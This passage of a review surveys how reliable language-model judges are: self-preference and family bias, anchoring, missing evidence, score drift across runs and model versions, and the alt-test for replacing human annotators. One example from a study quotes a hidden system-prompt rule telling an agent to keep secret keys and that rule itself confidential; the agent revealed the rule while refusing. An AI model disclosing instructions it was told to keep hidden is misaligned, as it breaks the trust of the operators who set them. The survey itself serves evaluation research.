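The effect of formatting has been measured less. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's warning that polished writing can raise scores on unrelated criteria such as factual accuracy. Google recommends using a separate judge for each criterion. That may help with formatting, but in the Guardian experiment, forced choices on separate criteria made order errors more common in seven of eight settings. Anyone who follows Google's advice should therefore also check the effect of order.

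### Preference for a model's own or related outputs

A judge may rank its own answers highly because they are good. To separate quality from favouritism, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. An answer's self-preference is the average rank given by the seven other judges minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. For example, if the other judges give an answer an average rank of 4.2 and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is 1.2 places.

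All eight model judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favoured their own responses, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. The preference persisted when the judges had no rubric. Naming the models reduced it by only 0.09 places, so it doesn't seem to depend on knowing who wrote each response. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

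Familiarity is one likely cause of judges' preference for text from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open-weight models, with no judge grading its own outputs. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to other text. Controlling for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%, which suggests that familiarity matters but does not prove that it causes the preference. Familiarity may also not be the only cause, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found some self-preference among the outputs most predictable to the judges, clearly on coding tasks and only slightly on health conversations.

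Shared mistakes may also cause apparent self-preference. If a model wrongly states in an answer that a drug is safe, it will make the same mistake when it judges that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges' apparent self-preference with a baseline from models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the baseline accounted for almost 99% of it, which suggests that the judges mostly could not tell which answers were right. On MMLU, though, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Ansari and colleagues' measure controls for differences in answer quality, but it cannot separate favouritism from shared mistakes.

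Preference for related models is smaller but can still change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that a candidate received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. On the leaderboard of AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were smaller than that. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for others is easier but misleading. That method put Qwen's bias at 16 points, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest, and Yi's at about zero because Yi's were the weakest. The corrected figure was 7.6 points for both. An earlier study, *Play Favorites* (2025), found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

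The obvious remedy is to use judges from other families. When *CoEval* (2026) dropped every judge that shared a vendor with the model under test, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016. That panel was already mixed, however, and the remedy would matter more with a single judge. It also means that different models face different judges, so a model may score higher or lower because its judges are unusually lenient or strict.

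### Anchoring on labels and references

Anchoring means giving too much weight to something in the prompt that the judge is supposed to check. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied judges of systems that decide whether two database entries refer to the same thing. The judge saw the entries and the system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored the decision from 0 to 10. Reversing only the decision moved the score by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs.

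That alone does not show an error, because a good judge should lower its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one. How well the judges separated right decisions from wrong ones is more telling. The chance that a right decision got the higher score ranged from 12% to 87%, where guessing would give 50%. When the same models classified the entries themselves without seeing a decision, they separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly for distinctive names and with a score of 93% to 95% for medical terms. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's results favour hiding the decision, letting the model make its own, and using a program to compare the two. This is cheap, but it only works when the answer is short enough for a program to check.

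Other cues can also mislead a judge, such as an appeal to authority or a user's stated preference. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), judges' accuracy with such cues ranged from 50.5% to 97%, depending on the model and the cue. Having a second judge from the same family check the first recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Among judges from other families, the best checker depended on the cue.

Judges can also rely too heavily on a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), judges looked for errors in news summaries. Giving them the original article improved their precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, although a reference did help on questions with a single right answer. *RAVEL* had found a reference useful for judging writing, but its judges were rating quality, and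 a good text can show the standard to aim for. The same risk applies when judging the tenants' adviser. If the lawyer's answer recommends negotiating with the landlord, the judge may fail an answer that recommends a different but equally lawful step.

### Evidence that the judge never saw

Judges cannot detect some errors from the answer alone. In one case from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

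Model judges often misjudge factual claims when they can't see the source documents, and paying for a stronger judge does not solve this. On a set of claims that people had checked against source documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents, where guessing would score 50%. With the documents, the same judges reached 77.5% to 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the documents was still about 19 points more accurate than the best judge without them.

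When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Giving it the wrong document does more damage. A plausible but irrelevant one of the same length raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Missing evidence is especially harmful when a system revises its work in response to the judge. On a test of following instructions, feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while simply telling the system to revise raised it to 87%.

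### Long agent transcripts

A coding agent's transcript can be hard to judge even when it contains all the evidence, because the relevant step is somewhere among dozens of commands and file changes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria, some about research reports and some about coding transcripts. In one example, a hidden instruction told an agent never to reveal secret keys or mention the rule against doing so. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule. The judge wrongly marked the instruction as kept hidden, apparently because the refusal was correct.

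| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best judge, balanced accuracy | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators, balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are thus about as accurate as people here, at least on clear criteria. Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Most judges were less accurate on coding transcripts, and a judge's average could hide a specific weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about planning but 72.1% on those about tool use, which can require checking every command in the transcript. Asking about several criteria in one call saves money but lowers accuracy. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs improves accuracy, though each extra run helps less. Showing the judge only the relevant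 steps might also help, as it did with source documents, but only if those steps include any command that broke a rule.

### Panels of judges

A panel of different models can cancel out errors that its members do not share. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. Having a single judge write its own rubric for the question reduced contradictions between the two orders of presenting the answers by 16%, so a panel is not always the least expensive way to improve consistency. A panel needs at least one call per member and cannot remove an error that all its members make, such as the models' shared tendency in *NormasTCU* to rate documents as more relevant than people did. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families in a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a balanced panel.

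### Reducing false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of panel, used by MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each of its 21 judges looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's safety, giving away too much of an answer or stopping mid-sentence. The judges review conversations afterwards and send possible failures to analysts, who decide whether to change the product. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

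The analysts were getting far too many false alarms. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures flagged over six months, it did not confirm 94% of them. The team made three changes:

- It ran the same judge on the same case up to five times and flagged the case only if every run failed it. The process stopped at the first pass, which kept costs low, and split verdicts went to a lower-priority record.
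- It chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- It softened many of the rubrics. Depending on the evaluator, a failure now had to be unambiguous, had to dominate the response, or had to show in the response as a whole instead of in any one item on a checklist.

Flagging an answer only when every run of a judge fails it can raise precision. The adviser's judge from the running example fails 70% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are incorrect, a single run flags 70 incorrect answers and 990 correct ones, so its precision is under 7%. If three runs made independent errors, all three would fail about 34 of the incorrect answers and 10 of the correct ones. Precision would rise to over 75%, but two thirds of the incorrect answers would be missed. Runs of the same model tend to repeat their mistakes,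 so in practice requiring all three to agree raises precision less and misses fewer incorrect answers than this calculation suggests.

The team built two synthetic test sets to check that the evaluators could still catch serious problems. The first contained 2,482 varied cases, used to measure how often evaluators raised a flag, and the second contained 570 severe failures that they should always catch.

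| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 varied cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that pointed to a real failure | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe cases caught, range across evaluators | 73.3% to 100% | 100% |

Analysts now have 45 false alarms to read on these cases instead of 3,978, which is a large improvement. But 30 of the 43 real failures were malformed or truncated responses, which are among the easiest to recognise. Only 13 of the other 58 flags were correct, a precision of 22%.

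The synthetic test sets do not measure precision on real traffic, where failures are rarer and may look different. The team also chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases on which it reports results, so the results are probably better than they would be on new cases. It checked only the flagged cases, so the number of failures the evaluators missed is unknown. The severe set cannot be used to estimate that number, because the team deliberately left out borderline cases. That set is also small for some evaluators. An evaluator that caught all 12 cases could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

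Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also audited the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, which makes the two precision figures less comparable. They accept a greater risk of missing moderate failures because analysts' time is scarce, and they warn against using the same unanimity rule for real-time moderation.

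## How much do scores move when the run, the prompt or the model version changes?

In the running example, the judge passed 66% of the answers from the tenants' adviser in one run, with one model and one prompt. Running the judge again usually changes such an average very little, but a new prompt or a new release of the model can change it a lot.

### Running the same judge again

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but in practice its output still varies a little. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of them the same score every time. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few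 as 70% at temperature 1.

Most of this variation averages out, because random errors raise some scores and lower others. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. The scores of between 10% and 14% of the answers varied across the five gradings, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

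Variation between runs can matter on smaller test sets. Peng and colleagues reran six judges on a fifth of their yes-or-no criteria at temperature 1. On coding transcripts, the standard deviation of a judge's overall accuracy across runs ranged from 0.25 points (Seed 2.0 Pro) to 1.08 points (Qwen3.5-27B). A one-point gap between two judges on such a test may therefore be due to chance.

Averaging several runs gives a steadier score but not necessarily a more accurate one. Tiwari's two small judges agreed poorly with people, even though their repeated scores for an answer had average standard deviations of only 0.28 and 0.40 points out of 100. Majority voting can also make a judge less accurate. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on coding transcripts was 0.6 points higher with a majority vote of three runs than with a single run, but 3.6 points lower with a vote of nine.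 The model was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, and on those, extra votes made the wrong verdict more likely.

### Prompts, scales and models compared

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the prompt, rating scale and model in one experiment. Ten recent models rated how positive 501 sentences were and how toxic 521 others were. Each model used three prompts, from a bare instruction to detailed guidance with many examples, and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which made 120 judges for each task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the scores to the 1–7 scale and compared them with average human ratings, from 10 people per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

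The table gives the change in a judge's bias when only one of these choices changed, in points on the 1–7 scale.

| Choice changed | Sentiment: average change | Sentiment: largest change | Toxicity: average change | Toxicity: largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on sentiment scores, but the scale had a larger effect on toxicity scores, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff's conclusion that the model matters most doesn't hold for both. Most of the scale's effect on toxicity scores came from the −3 to 3 scale. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because a zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Without that scale, the average effect of changing scales falls to 0.07 points and the model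 matters most. Detailed prompts that explained what each score meant also reduced the problem.

Most of these effects are small. The average judge was 0.11 points away from the human average, and 7% of judges were more than 0.3 points away. However, no model was always best. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed with people more than any other model did in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, but it ranked ninth in two others. The model that comes first in a test with a single prompt and scale may therefore not come first under another reasonable set-up. Averaging three judges that used different models, and could also use different prompts and scales, reduced bias by 35% to 37%.

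In a second task, the same ten models marked 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very hard questions. The judges saw the correct answer, and their accuracy averaged 96.5%. Reducing the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference. The prompt had little effect on accuracy but changed the mix of errors. Wrong answers that the judge passed made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest.

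The errors were few despite that 29-point drop. The error counts imply that judges with the shortest prompt overstated Gemini's score by about 2.1 percentage points on average, and judges with the longest by 0.2. Switching models had a larger effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash overstated the score by about 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra understated it by 0.8, so the score for the same answers could differ by more than six points depending on the judge. Part of this gap may come from Gemini's preference for a related model's answers. The accuracy figures are also somewhat too high, because the reference label for 553 of the 600 answers was the judges' own near-unanimous verdict, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct.

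Prompts can have larger effects on harder material. Peng and colleagues told judges either to accept equivalent wording or to require that each criterion be met explicitly and in full. On research reports, neither instruction changed accuracy by more than 4 points. On coding transcripts, the strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They suggest that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi was the strongest of the six models they tested. The sample had only about 170 coding criteria, of which perhaps 30 were unmet, so a few verdicts could move the result by several points. Even so, a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another.

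Changing the form of a rubric can change scores even when the standard stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a 1,000-point scale by adding up marks for five skills. Asking for one overall mark instead changed some models' average score by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

### New versions of the same model

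Sunkavalli's 12 judges differed greatly in strictness. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human markers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Even so, every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Some of the largest differences in strictness were between successive models from one company.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
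|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Random variation between repeated runs cannot explain these changes. When a judge regraded the same essay at temperature 0.7, its marks had a standard deviation of about 43 points. If those errors are independent, they would typically shift the average of 977 essays by only 43/√977, or about 1.4 points.

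The table shows that newer versions of a judge can be either stricter or more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter on proposals for machine learning research, keeping the prompt fixed. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by almost three quarters of a standard deviation.

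Average scores can also hide a more serious change, a loss of spread. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores useless for choosing between them. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread. On code reviews, its scores still separated good work from bad. A user who read a few of its comments, or tested it on another task, could easily have missed the failure.

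If a research group had used these judges to select the best 30% of proposals, changing the version would have replaced 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of that is noise, since running the same version twice also changes the selection. Beyond this noise, the new version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma changed the order most because its new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

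Essays and research proposals are both hard to grade, so these changes are probably larger than they would be with clear yes-or-no criteria. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that design affected judges' scores more for toxicity, where people disagreed more, than for sentiment.

### Product names and retired models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by 133 points on the same essays, so "graded by Claude Sonnet" does not identify the judge. Even a version number may not be enough. Sunkavalli notes that some of the names used to call a hosted model are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a different release. Peng and colleagues used one model under a name that includes a release date, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, but another under a name without one, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, so they also recorded the day they used each model. Even if the model stays the same, the software and hardware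 that run it may affect its scores.

A provider can also withdraw a model. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of Sunkavalli's judges for the Brazilian essays, but the provider restricted access to it as a "legacy" model before the judges graded a set of English essays. All 12 of Sunkavalli's test requests to Sonnet 4 failed, so it has no scores for the English essays, and anyone without access can no longer reproduce its scores for the Brazilian ones. Models with downloadable weights avoid this risk because evaluators can keep a copy of the files.

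A judge model can change without announcement, so when the score of a system in daily use falls, either the system or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a method for telling these apart. It simulates a changed judge by substituting a smaller model or by telling the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. A simpler safeguard is to have the judge regularly rescore a few saved outputs. These outputs stay the same, so any shift in their scores larger than the usual variation between repeated runs must come from the judge.

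### The shelf life of fine-tuned judges

Saving a copy of a judge keeps its behaviour constant, but the models it evaluates continue to improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects judges trained for grading. They trained three open-weight models in three ways on answers to competition mathematics problems. Each training example paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Of the models that wrote the answers, the older ones solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

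All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining from scratch on newer answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. A mismatch between the judges' training data and the answers they judged seems to explain the drop better than the newer answers being harder, because eight of the nine retrained judges did better on newer answers than on older ones.

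Retraining did little harm to the grading of older answers. The retrained judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than the judges trained on those answers. Singh and colleagues also used one of the three training methods to continue training an existing judge on newer answers. This worked fairly well, reducing the drop on newer answers from a range of 1.6 to 5.5 points to a range of 0.4 to 2.9. New questions were a bigger problem than new models, with accuracy up to 10.2 points lower on questions absent from the training data than on familiar ones.

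The judges in this study were small, and the "newer" models date from 2024 and early 2025. The study does not show that a large general-purpose judge would be affected in the same way. But its results mean that a team with its own trained judge should check it against human labels again when the systems under evaluation change, even if the judge has not changed.

### Why scores shift more than rankings

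When a judge becomes stricter with every system, all the scores fall but their order can stay the same. Suppose the provider updates the model behind the adviser's judge, and the new version passes 80% of correct answers instead of 90%, and 10% of incorrect answers instead of 30%. A system whose true rate of correct answers is *t* now scores 0.8*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*), or 0.1 + 0.7*t*, instead of 0.3 + 0.6*t*.

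| System | True rate | Score from old judge | Score from new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' adviser | 60% | 66% | 52% |
| Improved adviser | 70% | 72% | 59% |
| Competing system | 90% | 84% | 73% |

Both judges rank the three systems correctly, but mixing their scores can mislead. If the developers compare the old judge's 66% for the original adviser with the new judge's 59% for the improved one, they will conclude that the adviser has become worse, when it has improved by 10 points. A fixed pass mark causes a similar problem, because a system that passed at 60% under the old judge may fail under the new one without having changed.

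Rankings are reliable only if the judge's errors are similar across systems. A new version that scores one system's style more harshly can reverse a close comparison, just as the new Gemma reordered the proposals. Rankings of systems are more stable than rankings of individual items because averaging over many items reduces the effect of the judge's errors on any one item. Most of the evidence on version changes comes from individual essays and proposals, so it probably overstates how often the order of systems would change.

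### A bridging check

Before replacing a judge, evaluators can have the old and new versions score the same outputs and compare both sets of scores with human labels. They need to do this while the old version is still available, or else keep its scores for those outputs. The adviser's 200 labelled answers would work as the test set.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed, out of 120 | 108 | 96 |
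| Incorrect answers passed, out of 80 | 24 | 8 |
| Pass rate | 66% | 52% |
| Agreement rate with humans | 82% | 84% |
| Judge bias, in percentage points | +6 | −8 |

Without the human labels, the evaluators would know only that the score had dropped by 14 points. The labels show that the new judge agrees with people slightly more often than the old one but has a larger bias, in the opposite direction. It is better at catching bad answers, but its raw scores are not directly comparable with the old judge's.

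Zhang and Yang propose a check for graded scores when the judge changes to a new version, using about 200 judge calls. Evaluators first check whether the new judge still separates good work from bad, and they should reject it if it gives more than half of the items the same score. Next, they check whether the ranking of the items changes more between the two versions than between two runs of the same version. If it does, they should rescore all the old items or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, they can adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang settled on their thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the sequence of checks is more useful than the exact cut-offs.

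The smaller the shift that matters, the more items the check needs. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays graded by both versions were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100. Adjusting each version's average to the human marks on 100 essays removed the false 133-point drop between the Sonnet versions, and the remaining error was usually within 13 points.

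The items must also resemble the ones the judge will grade. Zhang and Yang's check used 48 proposals, some chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on those proposals, but 0.73 stricter on the larger and more ordinary set. For Gemma, the check overstated the shift, which was 0.30 on the selected proposals and only 0.11 on the others. A random sample of recent outputs, with a few extra difficult cases analysed separately, would give a fairer estimate.

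## How can one test whether a judge may replace a human annotator?

An agreement rate of 82% is not enough to show whether the adviser's judge could do an annotator's work, because there is no established pass mark for agreement and human annotators would not agree perfectly with one another either. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore propose the alt-test, which checks whether a judge represents a human panel about as well as the panel's own members do. They recommend having at least three annotators independently label the same 50 to 100 items.

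### How the alt-test works

The evaluators leave out one annotator at a time. For each item, they score the judge's label and the left-out annotator's label by how well each matches the remaining annotators' labels. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the negative root mean squared difference from their ratings, so that higher is better.

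Next, the evaluators compute two advantage probabilities, *f* and *h*. *f* is the share of items on which the judge scores at least as high as the left-out annotator, and *h* is the share on which the annotator scores at least as high as the judge. Ties count towards both, so *f* and *h* usually add up to more than 1. The difference *d* = *h* − *f* is the share of items on which the annotator scores higher minus the share on which the judge does.

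Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues don't require it to be quite as good. They grant it an allowance, ε, and say that it beats the annotator if the data show that *d* is smaller than ε. The evidence comes from a paired t-test. Each item counts as +1 if the annotator is better, −1 if the judge is better and 0 if they tie. With *n* items and a standard deviation *s* of these values,

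*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*).

A strongly negative *t* favours the judge. With fewer than 30 items, evaluators should use a test that does not assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

Repeating this for every annotator gives one p-value each, and several tests mean several chances of a lucky win. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at 5% or less, even when the tests depend on one another. They do here, because each annotator's labels also help to decide the other annotators' tests. The evaluators sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in place *i* with the limit

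(*i* / *m*) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*).

For three annotators, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The evaluators find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and the judge beats the annotator with that p-value and all those before it. The judge's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats, and the judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5. Evaluators can set a higher threshold where mistakes would be serious.

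### The tenants' adviser as an example

Suppose three housing lawyers, A, B and C, each label the same 100 of the adviser's answers as correct or incorrect. The judge does better than A on an answer only when A disagrees with both colleagues and the judge agrees with them. It does worse only when it disagrees with all three lawyers.

Suppose the judge does better than A on 10 of 100 answers, A does better on 16, and they tie on the other 74. The judge then does at least as well as A on 84 answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 90, so A's net lead is 0.06. The standard deviation *s* is 0.509. With an ε of 0.2, *t* is (0.06 − 0.2) / (0.509 / 10), or about −2.8, and the p-value is 0.004. With an ε of 0.1, *t* is only about −0.8 and the p-value is 0.22, so the judge does not beat A.

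B disagrees with the other two lawyers and the judge on 14 answers, and C on 6.

| | Lawyer A | Lawyer B | Lawyer C | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at least as good | 84 | 84 | 84 | |
| Lawyer at least as good | 90 | 86 | 94 | |
| p-value, ε = 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 1 |
| p-value, ε = 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0 |
| p-value, ε = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0 |

The judge beats all three lawyers at 0.2 and none of them at 0.15 or 0.1. (Without the correction, it would also have passed at 0.15 by beating A and B.) Passing at 0.2 is good evidence that the judge falls short of the lawyers by less than the 20 points the evaluators were willing to accept. It does not mean that the judge is as good as a lawyer, since every lawyer did better in the direct comparison. Failing at 0.1 does not prove that the judge falls short by more than 10 points, since it would beat A and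 B at 0.1 and pass if the same rates held on about 700 answers.

### Comparing judges

The winning rate is a crude way to choose between judges because it depends on ε and, with three annotators, has only four possible values. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average advantage probability, the average of *f* over all annotators. For the adviser's judge it is 0.84, meaning that the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen lawyer's on 84% of answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge would score 1 if it always gave the panel's majority label or, on a numerical scale, the panel's average rating.

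Ties make this figure look generous. The lawyers' own average, *h*, is 0.90, and it would be sensible to publish the two together.

The average advantage probability is also useful when many people have each labelled only a few items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reported it instead of the winning rate because its 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, far too few for a separate test of each person. The advantage probability describes how the judge compares with people but gives no statistical grounds for deciding whether the judge may replace them.

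### Results so far

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tasks ranged from rating restaurant reviews to describing skin lesions. When the prompt contained instructions but no examples, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets, and 25 of the 56 model-dataset combinations passed.

No model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. The MT-Bench failure is weak evidence against the judges, because most of the 120 items had labels from only two people, so leaving one out meant comparing the judge with a single person. Each annotator had also labelled only about 82 items. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench about as often as they agreed with one another.

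On SummEval, putting four labelled examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0 to 0.59, in random subsets of 100 items. Calderon and colleagues think the examples showed the models how the experts used the scale. Examples helped less reliably elsewhere. They raised the average advantage probability in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but on a set of replies to queer teenagers seeking support, GPT-4o's winning rate fell from 0.55 to 0.03.

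These models are now old. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three inventors of the alt-test, reran the test on SummEval with 11 models, nearly all of them newer, using the best prompt for each. Six passed at an ε of 0.1, which is stricter than the original study's 0.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three experts.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used the alt-test in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* to find out whether open-weight models could grade students' answers in economics and medicine. They had 631 answers in German, 103 grading criteria and ratings from two to five people. They tried 15 models with many prompts. For 90 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations (42%) passed.

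The second figure is a better guide for anyone who plans to use one model with one prompt. The first is probably too optimistic, because some combinations will pass by chance when a team tries many on the same answers. The alt-test corrects for the number of annotators but not the number of prompts, so a team that picks the best of many combinations should test that one again on new items.

### Choosing the allowance

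The most obvious objection to the alt-test is that its result depends on ε, a number the evaluators choose. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They reason that experts warrant a higher value because replacing them saves more money and their labels are more reliable. In their data, almost no judge passed with an ε below 0.05, and almost every judge passed with one above 0.3. The suggested values therefore lie in the range where the choice of ε often decides the result.

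The rule also makes the test most lenient where evaluators hire experts, which is often where mistakes matter most. A hospital might reasonably want a smaller allowance for a judge of medical advice than for a judge of restaurant reviews, even though doctors cost more to hire. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes should influence ε and say that any value is valid if researchers can justify it. This is reasonable, but it lets researchers justify a value after seeing the result. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing ε in advance. They can also publish the smallest ε at which the judge passes, which is about 0.17 for the adviser's judge, so that readers can apply their own standard.

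A small sample makes the test harder for a judge to pass, which is safer than making it too easy. In the original study, judges that passed with an ε of 0.2 mostly needed fewer than 100 items, while an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used an ε of 0.15 for a small check in which three graduate students labelled one set of 74 questions and another of 72. If ties were as common there as in the adviser example, a judge would have to come within about 3 points of the students to pass.

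### When one label dominates

A judge can pass the alt-test without reading anything if nearly all the items have the same label. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 answers right and three lawyers label all 100 accurately. A judge that marks every answer right differs from the lawyers on only 5. Each lawyer's net lead over the judge is 0.05. Even at an ε of 0.1, each p-value is about 0.012, and the judge beats all three lawyers.

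Something similar happened on SummEval, where the experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the news article. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, was the only one to give the top score about as often. It passed the test for consistency with an average advantage probability of 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models. Across all four qualities, its ratings correlated with the experts' at just 0.12.

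As a remedy, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of its label's frequency. In the lawyers' example, the 5 incorrect answers together then count as much as the 95 correct ones. The judge's advantage probability drops from 0.95 to 0.5 while each lawyer's stays at 1, so the judge fails at any reasonable ε. Evaluators should use this version whenever one label is much more common than the others, although the result depends heavily on a few rare items.

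### Equivalence testing

Another test is whether replacing a person with the judge changes how well the panel agrees. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance. They compute alpha for a group of people, then recompute it with the model replacing each person in turn.

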